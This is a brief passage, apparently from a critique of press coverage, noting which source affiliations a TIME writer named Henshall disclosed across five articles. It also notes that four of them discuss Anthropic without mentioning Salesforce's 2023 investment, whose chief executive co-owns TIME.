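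Henshall disclosed some of his sources' connections, including Barnes's past work at OpenAI and Hendrycks's role as safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI. He disclosed no interest of his own in any of the five articles. Four discuss Anthropic without mentioning its 2023 investment from Salesforce, whose chief executive, Marc Benioff, owns TIME with his wife.
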